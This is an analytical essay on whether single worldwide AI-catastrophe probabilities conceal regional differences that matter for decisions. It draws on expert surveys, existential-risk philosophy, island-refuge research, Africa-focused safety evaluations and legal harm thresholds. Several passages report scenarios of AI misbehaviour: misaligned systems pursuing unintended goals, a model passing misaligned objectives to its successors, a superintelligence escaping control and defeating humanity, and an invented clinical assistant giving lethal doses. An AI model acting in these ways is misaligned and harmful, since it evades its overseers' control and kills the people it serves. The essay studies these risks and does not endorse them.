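# Do worldwide AI catastrophe probabilities hide regional differences that matter for decisions?

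## Worldwide AI risk figures and what they average over

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death or comparable damage to civilisation. Forecasters usually give its probability as a single number for the whole world. In public debate this number is called p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and estimates vary enormously. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any estimate a wild guess. Some people use "doom" to mean only human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

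Each of these numbers is a worldwide figure, a single probability of an AI-caused catastrophe for the world as a whole. A regional estimate is a judgement of AI risk for one country, bloc or continent, given as a number or a ranking. Worldwide figures may conceal large differences between regions, but a difference is decision-relevant only if knowing it could change which option a decision-maker should choose. For example, if a foundation learns that one country faces twice the AI risk of its neighbour, the difference is not relevant to its funding decision if the best use of its money is a research laboratory on another continent either way.

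### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most precisely defined recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), describes a panel of 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute weights to match the US population.

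The ninth wave of the survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. As the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, counted against everyone living when the five years begin. Forecasters answered separately for two futures. Under slow progress, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

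| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises the gap between the two futures as roughly fivefold, which is accurate for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is about twelve. Both optimists and pessimists explained the gap by saying that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to count as a catastrophe. Some expected smaller warning events to prompt protective rules first.

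Forecasters also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert estimate was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute calculated the share of the total risk that each respondent attributed to AI. The median share among experts was about two-thirds with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress.

The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050, compared with between 1% and 5% for an event that kills a tenth of humanity by the same date. For the smaller event, the median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. The wave also included questions on cybercrime losses and on democratic backsliding in large economies, but its catastrophe forecasts, as the institute presents them, cover the world as a whole.

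### The MIT and University of Queensland study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 AI risks, run by a team from MIT and the University of Queensland. The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers, in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

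Catastrophic harm meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. If governments and companies add no new safeguards, the panel on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest probability at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% and the centralisation of power at 18.0%. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

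The Delphi study's 21.5% and LEAP's 0.08% or 1% for the same year differ mostly because the two panels were estimating different events. LEAP's threshold of a tenth of humanity is about 830 million people, several hundred times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths. The Delphi definition also includes an event that kills nobody but costs $100 billion. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* obscured this by opening with a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions". Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Part of the remaining gap may come from the choice of panel, since specialists in a risk tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. How far anyone should trust such probabilities is disputed. The Delphi study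 did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and adding its 18 percentages would not give that figure because the risks overlap.

The study breaks down vulnerability by type of actor and economic sector rather than by region. Experts rated how vulnerable seven types of actor are to each risk, including developers of general-purpose AI, its users, and "affected stakeholders", who are affected by AI decisions without using the system. Users and affected stakeholders received median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk, while providers of AI infrastructure, such as cloud companies, mostly received a 2. Of 14 economic sectors, the experts rated information, national security and finance the most vulnerable, and accommodation and food services, agriculture and manufacturing less so. The panel assigned primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to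 governments, regulators and standards bodies, so the people most at risk are seldom best placed to act.

The paper does not break down any of its ratings by country, so a bank in Nairobi and a bank in Frankfurt share one sector score. It reports region only for the experts. Of the 211 whose home region it records, 91 came from North America, 76 from Europe, 17 from Asia and two from Africa. Some experts evidently had geography in mind. One, commenting on AI-generated toxic content, wrote that coordinated campaigns could produce "severe, localized impacts in some jurisdictions with weaker institutions". The rating form had no place to record which jurisdictions, or how much worse they would fare.

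### Averaging over forecasters, causes and places

A single number for AI risk can merge information in three ways, and complaints about such numbers often mix them up.

The most familiar kind of averaging is over forecasters. LEAP reports the median expert and the Delphi study reports the mean of its panel, and the choice matters when opinions differ widely. If five people answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 60%, the median is 2% and the mean is 13.8%. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between forecasters accounted for 51% of the total variation in expert forecasts over the panel's first three waves, and each forecaster's own uncertainty for the other 49%. Geography plays a minor part in this kind of averaging, through where the forecasters live. About 60% of the experts whom LEAP aims to represent live in North America, and 79%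 of the Delphi panel came from North America or Europe. A panel with more members from Lagos or Jakarta might give different answers, which could be a good reason to recruit one, but if it answered the same question it would still produce a worldwide figure.

A number can also average over causes and scenarios. LEAP's 10% covers every way AI might kill a tenth of humanity, including an engineered pandemic, a war or a system that escapes control. The Delphi study separates many of these causes, and LEAP separates slow progress from rapid. Combining LEAP's two scenarios into one figure requires a probability for each. If they were equally likely and nothing in between were possible, 2% and 10% by 2100 would average to 6%. The panel's published answers don't include those probabilities. In 2025 the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid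 scenario, and 28% to choose the slow one. These expected shares differ from probabilities of the scenarios, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote differs from a 55% chance of victory. The institute first described the shares as probabilities and corrected the wording after readers objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

The averaging that matters for regional differences is over places, and neither study breaks down catastrophic risk by region. Suppose the world is divided into regions, where w is a region's share of the world's population and d is the fraction of its people who die in the disaster. The fraction of humanity that dies is then the sum of w × d over all regions. LEAP's figure is the probability that this sum exceeds 0.10 within five years. The threshold applies to the population-weighted average of regional death rates, so the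 figure is not an average of regional probabilities.

Kenya, for example, has about 0.7% of the world's population, so if AI killed everyone there and nobody else, the sum would be 0.007, less than a tenth of what the definition requires. If the chance of such an event were 20% and the chance of anything larger were zero, the worldwide figure would still be zero. Even a large, rich country such as the United States, with about 4% of the world's population, would fall short on its own. Only India and China have enough people for the loss of a single country's population to meet the definition.

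A worldwide probability of catastrophe also doesn't show how the risk differs between regions. A figure of 5% is consistent with every catastrophe killing a tenth of the people in every country, or with every catastrophe killing most people on one continent and sparing the rest of the world. A health ministry deciding how much to spend on emergency stocks would want to know which of these it faced.

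A lower threshold solves part of the problem. The death of everyone in Kenya would far exceed the Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths, but the study's percentage would still not show where the deaths were likely. The study's scale also ranks events by how far they spread, so an event confined to one country can get a lower rating however badly it affects the people there. The breakdown of democratic institutions and an "authoritarian takeover" counts as severe, one level below catastrophic, whereas "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" counts as catastrophic. Likewise, a power failure across several cities is severe, and one across several countries is catastrophic.

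Forecasters do give separate answers for different regions on other subjects. In LEAP's next wave, in June and July 2026, the panel forecast economic growth separately for advanced economies and for emerging and developing ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects growth in advanced economies to reach 5% a year in 2050, more than double the recent trend. The median forecast for emerging and developing economies is close to 6%, about what they averaged in the 2000s. A single worldwide growth rate would have hidden that contrast. Growth is easier to forecast than catastrophe because economists have decades of national records to start from, but the example at least shows that such a panel can answer a regional question.

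### Terms for locating risk

Asking where AI risk lies requires specifying which risk. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals that its developers and users did not intend. The Delphi panel estimated about a 17% chance that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 without new safeguards, and 9% with them. Misuse is people using AI to deliberately cause harm, for example through cyber or biological attacks. Lock-in is AI making a regime or a distribution of power very hard to reverse, as when a government automates its police and army and no longer depends on people who might refuse orders.

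The three dangers can have quite different geographies because each has a place of origin, where the dangerous system or act comes from, and a place of harm, where the damage occurs. For example, a company in one country might train an AI model that a criminal group in a second country uses to write malicious software, which disrupts hospitals and kills patients in a third. A map of AI companies would mark the first country and a map of deaths would mark the third, so the two maps would be useful to different people. This separation also limits what a single government can do. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, notes that one country's rules on dangerous AI may fail to protect the world while other countries have none.

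Risk analysts distinguish hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the source of danger, here the criminals and their model. Exposure is the people and systems the hazard can reach, such as every hospital whose computers the malicious software can enter. Vulnerability is the set of weaknesses that let the hazard cause serious harm, such as a hospital having no backups and no way to treat patients using paper records. Saeri and colleagues combined exposure and sensitivity to harm in one vulnerability rating. For comparing countries, it is better to keep exposure and vulnerability separate, because one can be high where the other is low. A rich country with digital hospitals has high exposure but perhaps good backups, while a poor one may have fewer systems to attack but much less capacity to recover.

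Countries also differ greatly in compute and state capacity. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. It mainly affects where a catastrophe could originate, since frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, requires a great deal of it. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions: to tax, enforce rules, provide services and respond to emergencies. It affects both origin and harm, because a state needs it to supervise a laboratory at home and to keep water and medicine moving after an attack from abroad. Similar limits apply to AI's benefits. Many forecasters on the LEAP panel doubted that new treatments discovered by AI would do much in the near term to reduce deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, because poverty and inadequate health systems keep those deaths high.

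These terms help distinguish three positions on regional risk. The first is that a single worldwide figure is enough, because the worst hazards would reach everyone wherever they began. The second is that risk depends on place, because hazard, exposure and vulnerability differ enough between countries to change what people should do. The third is that nobody can estimate regional probabilities well enough to use them, even if such differences exist.

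## The case for a single worldwide figure

The case for a single figure is strongest for the worst disasters. If AI killed everyone, people in Kenya and Norway would all die, so the probability of that outcome is the same for every country. This reasoning comes from work on existential risk, which is concerned with humanity's whole future as well as the deaths a disaster causes.

### Existential risk

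The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. He judges how serious a risk is by its probability, its scope (how many people it threatens) and its severity (how badly it would affect them). Scope and severity form a grid. The lowest level of severity is imperceptible, and Bostrom gives these examples of the two levels above it:

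| Scope | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Trans-generational | Dark age | Ageing |
| Pan-generational | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential catastrophe |

A catastrophe is "local" if it affects one region or a distinct group of people, so one confined to a single country is local even if it destroys that country completely. Trans-generational harm affects many generations, and pan-generational harm affects all or almost all future ones. An existential catastrophe affects everyone alive and everyone who would have lived later, so it makes little sense to ask which country it happens in.

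Bostrom's reasoning supports a worldwide figure for existential catastrophe, but the experts in the LEAP survey forecast a different event, the death of a tenth of humanity. That loss would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt, and a permanent worldwide dictatorship could be existential without killing anyone.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord similarly defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. He deliberately excludes "new dark ages" from which humanity would eventually emerge. He estimated the probability of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. He rounded most of these estimates to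 the nearest factor of ten. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that none of them had changed much, though he thought nuclear risk had risen and climate risk had fallen.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, who now leads it, make a much stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if any group anywhere builds artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) using anything like current techniques and understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They say that this isn't hyperbole, but also that people can still prevent such a system from being built. On this view, the outcome is the same wherever the system is built and wherever people live.

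The claim is conditional, so a worldwide figure also requires an estimate of how likely anyone is to build superintelligence this way. A review in Lawfare points out that the book is mainly about what would happen if engineers succeeded. If the chance of someone succeeding were 40% and the book is right about the result, the worldwide figure would be at least 40%. Someone who put that chance at 5% could accept the book's argument about what happens next and still arrive at a much lower figure.

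### From common fate to one number

The argument for a single figure starts from the risk that all countries share. A country's risk has two parts: the probability g that AI destroys everyone, and the probability r that it devastates that country but spares others. If these outcomes exclude each other, the country's total risk is g + r. Suppose g is 5% and r ranges from zero in the safest country to 0.5% in the most exposed, so total risk ranges only from 5% to 5.5%. If g is instead 0.1% and r has the same range, the most exposed country faces six times the risk of the safest. National totals are therefore nearly equal only if g is large compared with the differences in r.

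Defenders of a single figure can add that the danger comes from a small number of developers. In his 2024 talk, Ord said that AI development now needed so much compute that a nonprofit or a rich company's side project could no longer run a leading laboratory, and that the largest companies on Earth had joined the race.

He returned to this concentration in Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (July 2026). If AI sharply accelerates AI research, he said, the first laboratory to reach that point could gain a lead worth many years of ordinary progress. A misaligned model that helped design its successor could also pass on its objectives, so one fault might affect a whole line of systems. Ord thinks such an explosive acceleration is credible but probably won't happen.

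If a few developers could endanger everyone, a breakdown of the risk by cause and developer is more useful to a funder or regulator than one by country harmed. It matters whether the danger is a misaligned system or an engineered virus, and which company's safeguards are weakest. Much of the literature is organised this way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sorts AI catastrophes into six types, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. It also describes them along seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional and whether it comes from one AI agent or from several interacting. One dimension, "reach", covers whether harm spreads beyond those directly involved, but none records where the harm occurs.

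The boundaries between causes are also unclear, however. The commentary *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* questions whether Ord's 1 in 10 for unaligned AI also covers deliberate misuse of powerful systems. When Ord discussed language models that help people make pathogens in his 2024 talk, he did so under pandemics rather than AI. The classification matters for regional differences because a pandemic, unlike a hostile superintelligence, can leave some countries much better off than others.

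The last part of the argument is about the size of the losses. Bostrom assumes that Earth will remain habitable for another billion years and could support at least a billion people at a time. At roughly a century per life, that allows for at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 100 million lives in expectation. If so, almost any reduction in existential risk outweighs the prevention of a regional disaster. Bostrom's rule of thumb, which he calls "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

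Bostrom's calculation depends on the contestable ethical assumptions that the value of lives adds up and that a life in the distant future counts as much as one today. He acknowledges unresolved problems in reasoning about tiny chances of enormous gains, and he offers maxipok as an aid to setting priorities rather than an absolute principle.

The case for taking extinction seriously holds even without counting future people. In the 2026 interview, Ord points out that a 1% chance of extinction means roughly 80 million expected deaths among people alive now, more than died in the Second World War. This argument gives less reason to ignore regional disasters, though, because the death of everyone in a large country would be on a comparable scale.

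Regional figures could also lead governments to spend too little on reducing existential risk. Bostrom calls reducing this risk a global public good, because every country benefits whether or not it pays, and even a large country receives only a small part of the benefit. A US government that counted only American lives would ignore about 96% of the people it could help to protect. A worldwide figure at least covers the losses in every country.

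Decision-makers still need to know where dangerous systems come from. Bostrom notes that avoiding an arms race may require every state to take part, since a single defector could cancel the benefits of cooperation. Negotiators would need to know which states could defect, even if everyone would suffer equally. Ord argues that neither Silicon Valley nor the West should decide to build superintelligence before most of the world has seriously considered it, because people in a few places would be imposing the risk on everyone.

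### Who would survive

The argument that every region would share the same fate is most convincing for a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to win any conflict with humanity easily, and a system that powerful could presumably reach even remote countries such as New Zealand. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would also leave people nowhere to flee.

Survival in a pandemic or nuclear war could depend heavily on location, whether or not AI helped start it. In *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (2020), the public health researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared 20 sovereign island states, each with more than 250,000 people and no land borders, in nine areas relevant to resilience. They wanted to identify the places where preparation and investment would do most for humanity's long-term survival. A later paper, *Optimizing Island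 Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, cites islands' relatively good performance during Covid-19 as support for the idea of island refuges, but notes that even the best candidates had weaknesses.

An older precedent is the 1918 influenza pandemic, which some islands escaped through effective quarantine, according to *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*. Both precedents involve a disease carried by travellers. An attacker using AI to design a pathogen could choose one that spreads for weeks before causing symptoms, or release it on several islands at once. The evidence therefore applies best to an AI-enabled pandemic that begins elsewhere and that border officials learn about in time.

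The research on nuclear war applies more directly to AI scenarios, because smoke blocks sunlight in the same way whether a general or a faulty AI system started the war. Wilson and Boyd identified five island nations likely to keep producing enough food even in an extreme nuclear winter: New Zealand, Australia, Iceland, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands (reported by the University of Otago, 2023). New Zealand's large food exports also give it a reserve. Researchers quoted in the NZ Herald calculated that if a tenth of a year's exports were in warehouses and shipping containers, they could feed the country for about 4.7 months. They warned that the advantage might not last, because New Zealand's farms depend on imported diesel, fertiliser, pesticides, seeds and machine parts.

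That dependence limits how much distance protects an island from cyberattacks. Malicious software can cross an ocean in seconds, and an island that avoided the attack could still lose the fuel and parts it buys from countries that were hit. The food studies bear on this loss of trade, but they don't show whether an island could keep its own power and payment systems running under attack. They also give no reason to expect an island to survive a superintelligence. *Islands as refuges* recommends islands for natural or low-technology catastrophes that are "neither too large nor too small".

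For some AI catastrophes, a country's location would make a large difference to its people's chances of survival. Boyd and Wilson's comparison also shows how this can affect decisions even for someone who cares only about humanity's long-term future. A foundation that wants to ensure some technological society survives has to decide where to build a refuge, and it can't use a worldwide probability to choose between Iceland and New Zealand.

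### Whether humanity would recover

Supporters of a single figure can accept all this and reply that disasters with survivors matter much less than extinction. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and civilisation might have a billion years ahead of it. Bostrom also expects humanity to rebuild eventually, even after a complete collapse of global civilisation, and he asks anyone who predicts a permanent collapse to explain why recovery would fail.

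He suggests some possible explanations himself. The catastrophe might permanently destroy a resource needed for recovery, or the human gene pool might deteriorate irreversibly. Someone might discover a way for tiny groups to bring down civilisation, and survivors might be unable to erase that knowledge. This last possibility seems especially relevant to AI, because surviving copies of a model that could design pathogens might threaten each attempt to rebuild.

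Toby Ord's low worldwide risk estimate for nuclear war rests partly on a judgement about two regions. In a passage quoted in *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*, he argues that nuclear war is unlikely to cause a permanent global collapse, especially given places such as New Zealand and south-east Australia. He expects them to escape direct attack and the worst of a nuclear winter, and to keep their institutions and most of their technology.

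A briefing from New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC) challenges Ord's assumption and notes that nobody has done a comparable update of the country's last major study of nuclear war in 35 years. Boyd and Wilson, in *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, are more hopeful that large islands could remain "nodes of persisting complexity", places where technological society continues. They argue that targeted preparation there could make global recovery more likely.

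Regional differences can matter even by Bostrom's standards. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe that wrecks most of the world but leaves survivors, and a 10% chance that they never recover. This adds 0.5 percentage points to existential risk. If preparing the right islands halved the chance of failed recovery, it would remove 0.25 points, an enormous gain for someone who values a millionth of a point. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of recovery. But if recovery is uncertain, maxipok itself gives a reason to find out which places could lead it.

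The argument for a single figure also assumes that the decision-maker is impartial. Bostrom proposes maxipok for people acting from "an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole", and says that someone advising a particular decision-maker might use that person's or body's own preferences instead. A health ministry has special duties to its own population and may have little influence over laboratories abroad. Even if g is ten times as large as r, the ministry may be able to reduce only r, for example by stockpiling medicines or preparing to close the borders. It would then need to know which disasters its own people could survive, and the worldwide figure leaves that out.

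## The case that risk depends on place

The argument that AI risk depends on place begins with disasters that some people would survive. If malicious software shuts down a national power grid for three days, a hospital with generators and enough fuel can keep its patients alive, while a hospital without them will lose patients on ventilators. The same attack can therefore be a disruption in one country and a catastrophe in another. Researchers who study earthquakes and floods have long reasoned this way. Writers on existential risk adopted the idea, and others then applied it to AI in poorer countries.

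### Vulnerability in existential-risk research

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Liu, Lauta and Maas argued that existential-risk researchers concentrated on spectacular events that could kill everyone directly. In their view, the field neglected the weaknesses through which lesser events might lead to the same result. They wrote risk as a product:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

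The paper puts no numbers into the formula, but a made-up example shows how risk can differ between countries. Suppose two countries each face a 10% chance of a cyberattack on their hospitals. In the richer country, an attack would reach 20% of patients and kill 1% of those it reached. In the poorer one, it would reach 50% and kill 4%. The expected death rate among patients is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.02%, in the richer country and 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.2%, in the poorer one, so the same hazard carries ten times the risk in the poorer country.

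Place would stop mattering if an AI system could reach and kill everyone, because exposure and vulnerability would then be 100% in both countries and the tenfold difference would disappear. Liu and colleagues accept this for hazards of enormous magnitude, such as a physics experiment that made our part of space uninhabitable. For lesser hazards, they argue that a resilient society might survive a cataclysm, while a fragile one could start to collapse after a minor shock.

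Some vulnerabilities, such as the need for food and air, come with being human. Others result from human choices, so governments can address them. For example, a state may never have built a defence, or may have built its power grid carelessly. An intelligence agency may keep quiet about a software flaw because it hopes to exploit it later. Liu and colleagues wrote about humanity as a whole, though, and did not compare countries. Many of their examples are global, such as the world's dependence on a few staple crops.

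### AI and the Global South

Singh and Vale's essay for the AI Now Institute, *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, uses Liu and colleagues' framework to make that comparison. "Global South" is a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Singh and Vale argue that discussion of existential risk reflects the concerns of rich countries, which develop most AI, and overlooks dangers that people in the South already face. They cite armed drones that the United States and Israel have used in the Middle East and Africa, and autonomous weapons that a UN panel reported in Libya in 2021. They also expect automation to take away outsourced work, such as call-centre jobs in the Philippines, and AI's demand for minerals and its electronic waste to damage the environment mostly in the South.

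Singh and Vale claim that these risks are "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those from superintelligence. Their evidence doesn't support this. For call centres, they cite a report that chatbots' share of use rose from less than 10% before the Covid-19 pandemic to almost 25% in 2021, but that figure doesn't measure lost jobs or deaths. None of the harms they describe seems likely to kill most of a country's people. They make a stronger case for the more modest point that societies differ in exposure and vulnerability, so how dangerous a hazard is depends on more than its nature. Accepting that point doesn't require neglecting superintelligence. Ashby argues in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy* that governments should address both.

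Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) looked further ahead in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. They consider AI that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and expect it to do disproportionate harm in countries with weak state institutions, frequent armed conflict, export industries built on cheap labour, and high trust in technology. They describe six possible outcomes: economic decline, more destructive wars, more durable dictatorships, mass manipulation, the subordination of local cultures, and mass death from misaligned AI.

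One of the more concrete arguments from Abungu and colleagues is that Africa already has many wars in which cheap autonomous weapons could be used. It had around 31 conflicts involving a state in 2020, and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. Sceptics reply that armed groups in poor countries lack the expertise and compute to use such weapons. Abungu and colleagues answer that foreign governments often supply these groups, and cite accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates sent drones and other weapons to the warring sides in Sudan.

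The evidence on manipulation is less direct. Surveys have found more trust in AI in Brazil, India and South Africa than in richer countries, and the paper gives adult literacy in sub-Saharan Africa as 66% in 2020, against 89% worldwide. But trusting a technology isn't the same as believing its falsehoods, and the study the paper cites on education tested belief in scientific misinformation rather than persuasion by AI. Myanmar offers a precedent for the general worry. The share of its people with internet access rose from under 1% in 2011 to roughly 44% in 2020, and users of the new platforms spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence.

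Abungu and colleagues also warn that misaligned AI could cause human extinction, but that danger would be the same in every country.

### Severe AI risk in African countries

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest statement so far of the view that risk depends on place. Unlike the previous two papers, it defines how much harm a country must suffer before the risk counts as severe. It examines safety evaluations, the tests that developers and outside researchers use to find dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Most of these tests assume conditions in rich countries, and the paper argues that they can miss ways AI might cause a disaster in Africa.

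Ireri and colleagues define a severe AI risk as a material risk that a frontier AI system will kill or gravely injure hundreds of people within a few weeks or thousands over months, or cause losses equal to 5% of a country's GDP. They set this scale by comparison with recent atrocities and political crises. For example, attacks in the Ethiopian town of Axum killed hundreds of civilians in about a day in November 2020, and the crisis after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election killed at least 3,000 people in five months.

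The harm must also pass two tests. Under the amplification test, a risk doesn't count as a severe AI risk if the disaster would have crossed the threshold without frontier AI. The suddenness test excludes harm that builds up slowly, on the assumption that societies can manage it and recover more easily.

Suppose clinics in several African countries use the same AI assistant to recommend drug doses, and a faulty update makes it recommend dangerous doses for a common childhood illness. If 3,000 children die within three months, and nurses working without the assistant would have given the right doses, the disaster passes both tests. If the assistant instead caused 100 deaths a year for a decade, those 1,000 deaths would fail the test of suddenness. Ireri and colleagues would treat them as a societal effect of AI that calls for other methods. They also acknowledge that their framework, which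 is designed to identify ways AI could magnify existing dangers, doesn't cover entirely new ones. They conclude that the mechanisms underlying misalignment are the same everywhere.

The dosing example is invented, but AI assistants are planned for such clinics. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary healthcare clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Ireri and colleagues report that only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of the 4.45 the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal health coverage. Fewer than half of Africans have electricity that works all or most of the time. Failures can also spread between services, as when a power cut stops water pumps and then closes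 a hospital.

These figures show that many health systems have little spare capacity, but they don't show how many people an AI failure would kill. Poor infrastructure can reduce exposure, because a clinic that can't keep a computer running can't depend on AI. The greatest danger may be in clinics with enough electricity and connectivity to rely on an AI assistant but too few staff to notice its mistakes. Ireri and colleagues point out that AI can also harm people who never go online, for instance if broadcasters read out AI-generated incitement on the radio. Most of their figures are regional averages, so a single estimate for Africa would hide differences between countries, just as a worldwide figure does.

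The paper's main historical analogy is malaria, which was once common across half the world. In 1955 the World Health Organization began a global campaign to eradicate it, using much the same strategy everywhere, largely spraying insecticide. The campaign succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where weak health services had to treat existing patients while money went to eradication. In 2021 malaria was still the fourth most common cause of death in Africa, but it was not among the top five on other continents. Ireri and colleagues conclude that the planners paid too much attention to the hazard, which was the same everywhere, and too little to exposure and vulnerability.

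The hazard wasn't quite the same, however. Mosquitoes in tropical Africa transmit malaria unusually efficiently, so the disease would have been harder to eliminate there even with a well-funded campaign. The analogy supports a narrower conclusion, that a safety measure's success in one region is poor evidence that it will work in another. That is enough to justify testing an AI medical assistant under the conditions in which African nurses will use it.

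### How harm thresholds treat small economies

Ireri and colleagues measure economic harm as a share of GDP because the same loss affects countries very differently. They compare a $200 billion disaster in Kenya and in Britain:

| | Kenya | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP | $130 billion | $3.6 trillion |
| $200 billion loss as a share of GDP | About 150% | About 6% |
| Foreign reserves | $10 billion | $175 billion |
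| Loss equal to 5% of GDP | $6.5 billion | $180 billion |

They expect such a loss to exhaust Kenya's reserves, threaten its currency and probably require an international bailout lasting decades. Britain could use its reserves, borrow the remaining $25 billion and recover much sooner, with insurers covering a significant part of the cost. Governments don't pay for rebuilding by first spending all their foreign reserves, but Britain can borrow more easily than Kenya.

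The comparison is also somewhat artificial, because a small economy has less to lose. A cyberattack that did $200 billion of damage in Britain would do far less in Kenya. A more realistic comparison is an attack that stops a tenth of all economic activity in each country for six months. This would cost each country 5% of its GDP, or $6.5 billion in Kenya and $180 billion in Britain. With a threshold of $100 billion, only the British disaster would count, though both countries would have lost the same share of their income.

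AI developers have used thresholds of roughly that size. Ireri and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 safety policy and OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which both refer to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Lawmakers have set much lower thresholds. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk using thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds, because amendments replaced its earlier definition with California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. New York's governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

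| | People harmed | Economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2023) | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | 5% of a country's GDP |

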